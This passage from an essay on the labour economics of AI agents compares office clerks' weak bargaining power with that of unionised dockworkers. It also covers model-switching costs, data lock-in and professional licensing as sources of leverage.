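The makers of AI models may have the weakest hold on customers of the four, as long as several of them sell models of similar quality. A firm that connects its systems through MCP can switch models without rebuilding the connections. Switching gets harder if the model's maker also owns the application and stores the firm's instructions, permissions and past work there. OpenAI and Anthropic sell both models and applications, so their customers might find it hard to leave even if they could easily replace the model.

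The companies that hold the furniture maker's records and its suppliers' records probably have the strongest position, because the furniture maker could replace its agent in a few weeks but would need far longer to move ten years of accounts. When a shopper is choosing between similar hotels, the agent probably has the stronger position, since any of the hotels will do and the agent picks one. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that works for its user from one that a platform lends out, and that distinction matters most in this second market.

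### Workers who cannot close a port

Capital & Main gives four reasons for dockworkers' high pay: there are few of them, they are skilled and productive, nobody can move their work elsewhere, and they have had strong unions. Most office workers are skilled too, but there are millions of them, an agent can do their work from a data center in another state, and in most countries few belong to unions that could stop an industry.

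A strike at a port stops thousands of businesses outside the dispute, and those businesses press for a settlement. A three-day strike by the furniture maker's clerks would only delay payments to some suppliers. The agent they were striking against could also handle many of the invoices while they were away, which would weaken the strike, whereas a crane in 1966 could not work without an operator.

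Greenspun advises young people to join a union that can shut down something important. He expects unionized teachers to keep their pay even if a robot can teach better, and wonders whether any union could shut down the data centers that run AI. These are guesses, but some workers have similar protection. The law may require a licensed person to sign off on a diagnosis or an audit, and a professional body that controls the licenses can bargain over how its members use agents. The members' clients can't go to an unlicensed competitor, much as importers couldn't go to a non-union port.

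Without such protection, even people who keep their jobs may lose bargaining power. On CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, Choudary argues that using AI to help workers does not guarantee their pay. If a beginner with an agent can match someone with 20 years' experience, the employer has less reason to pay for the experience. He expects the gains to go to people who build the systems or manage the risks. Cohere's data on tools suggest a more mixed result, because in some occupations agents would take the routine tasks and leave the specialized ones to workers.

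Dockworkers could also count tons and hours. A royalty on each ton gave them a share of rising traffic, and payroll records showed any drop in their hours. Office work has no obvious equivalent of a ton. Staff may handle more disputes with an agent's help, but usually only the employer has records of the time saved, and it can take the saving by not replacing people who leave.

The clerk's main asset is undocumented knowledge of how the firm settles disputes, and that knowledge loses much of its bargaining value once the clerk has written it down for an agent. The Pacific coast longshoremen negotiated as a group and got $29 million for giving up their work rules, but an employer can usually ask a clerk to document a procedure as part of the job.
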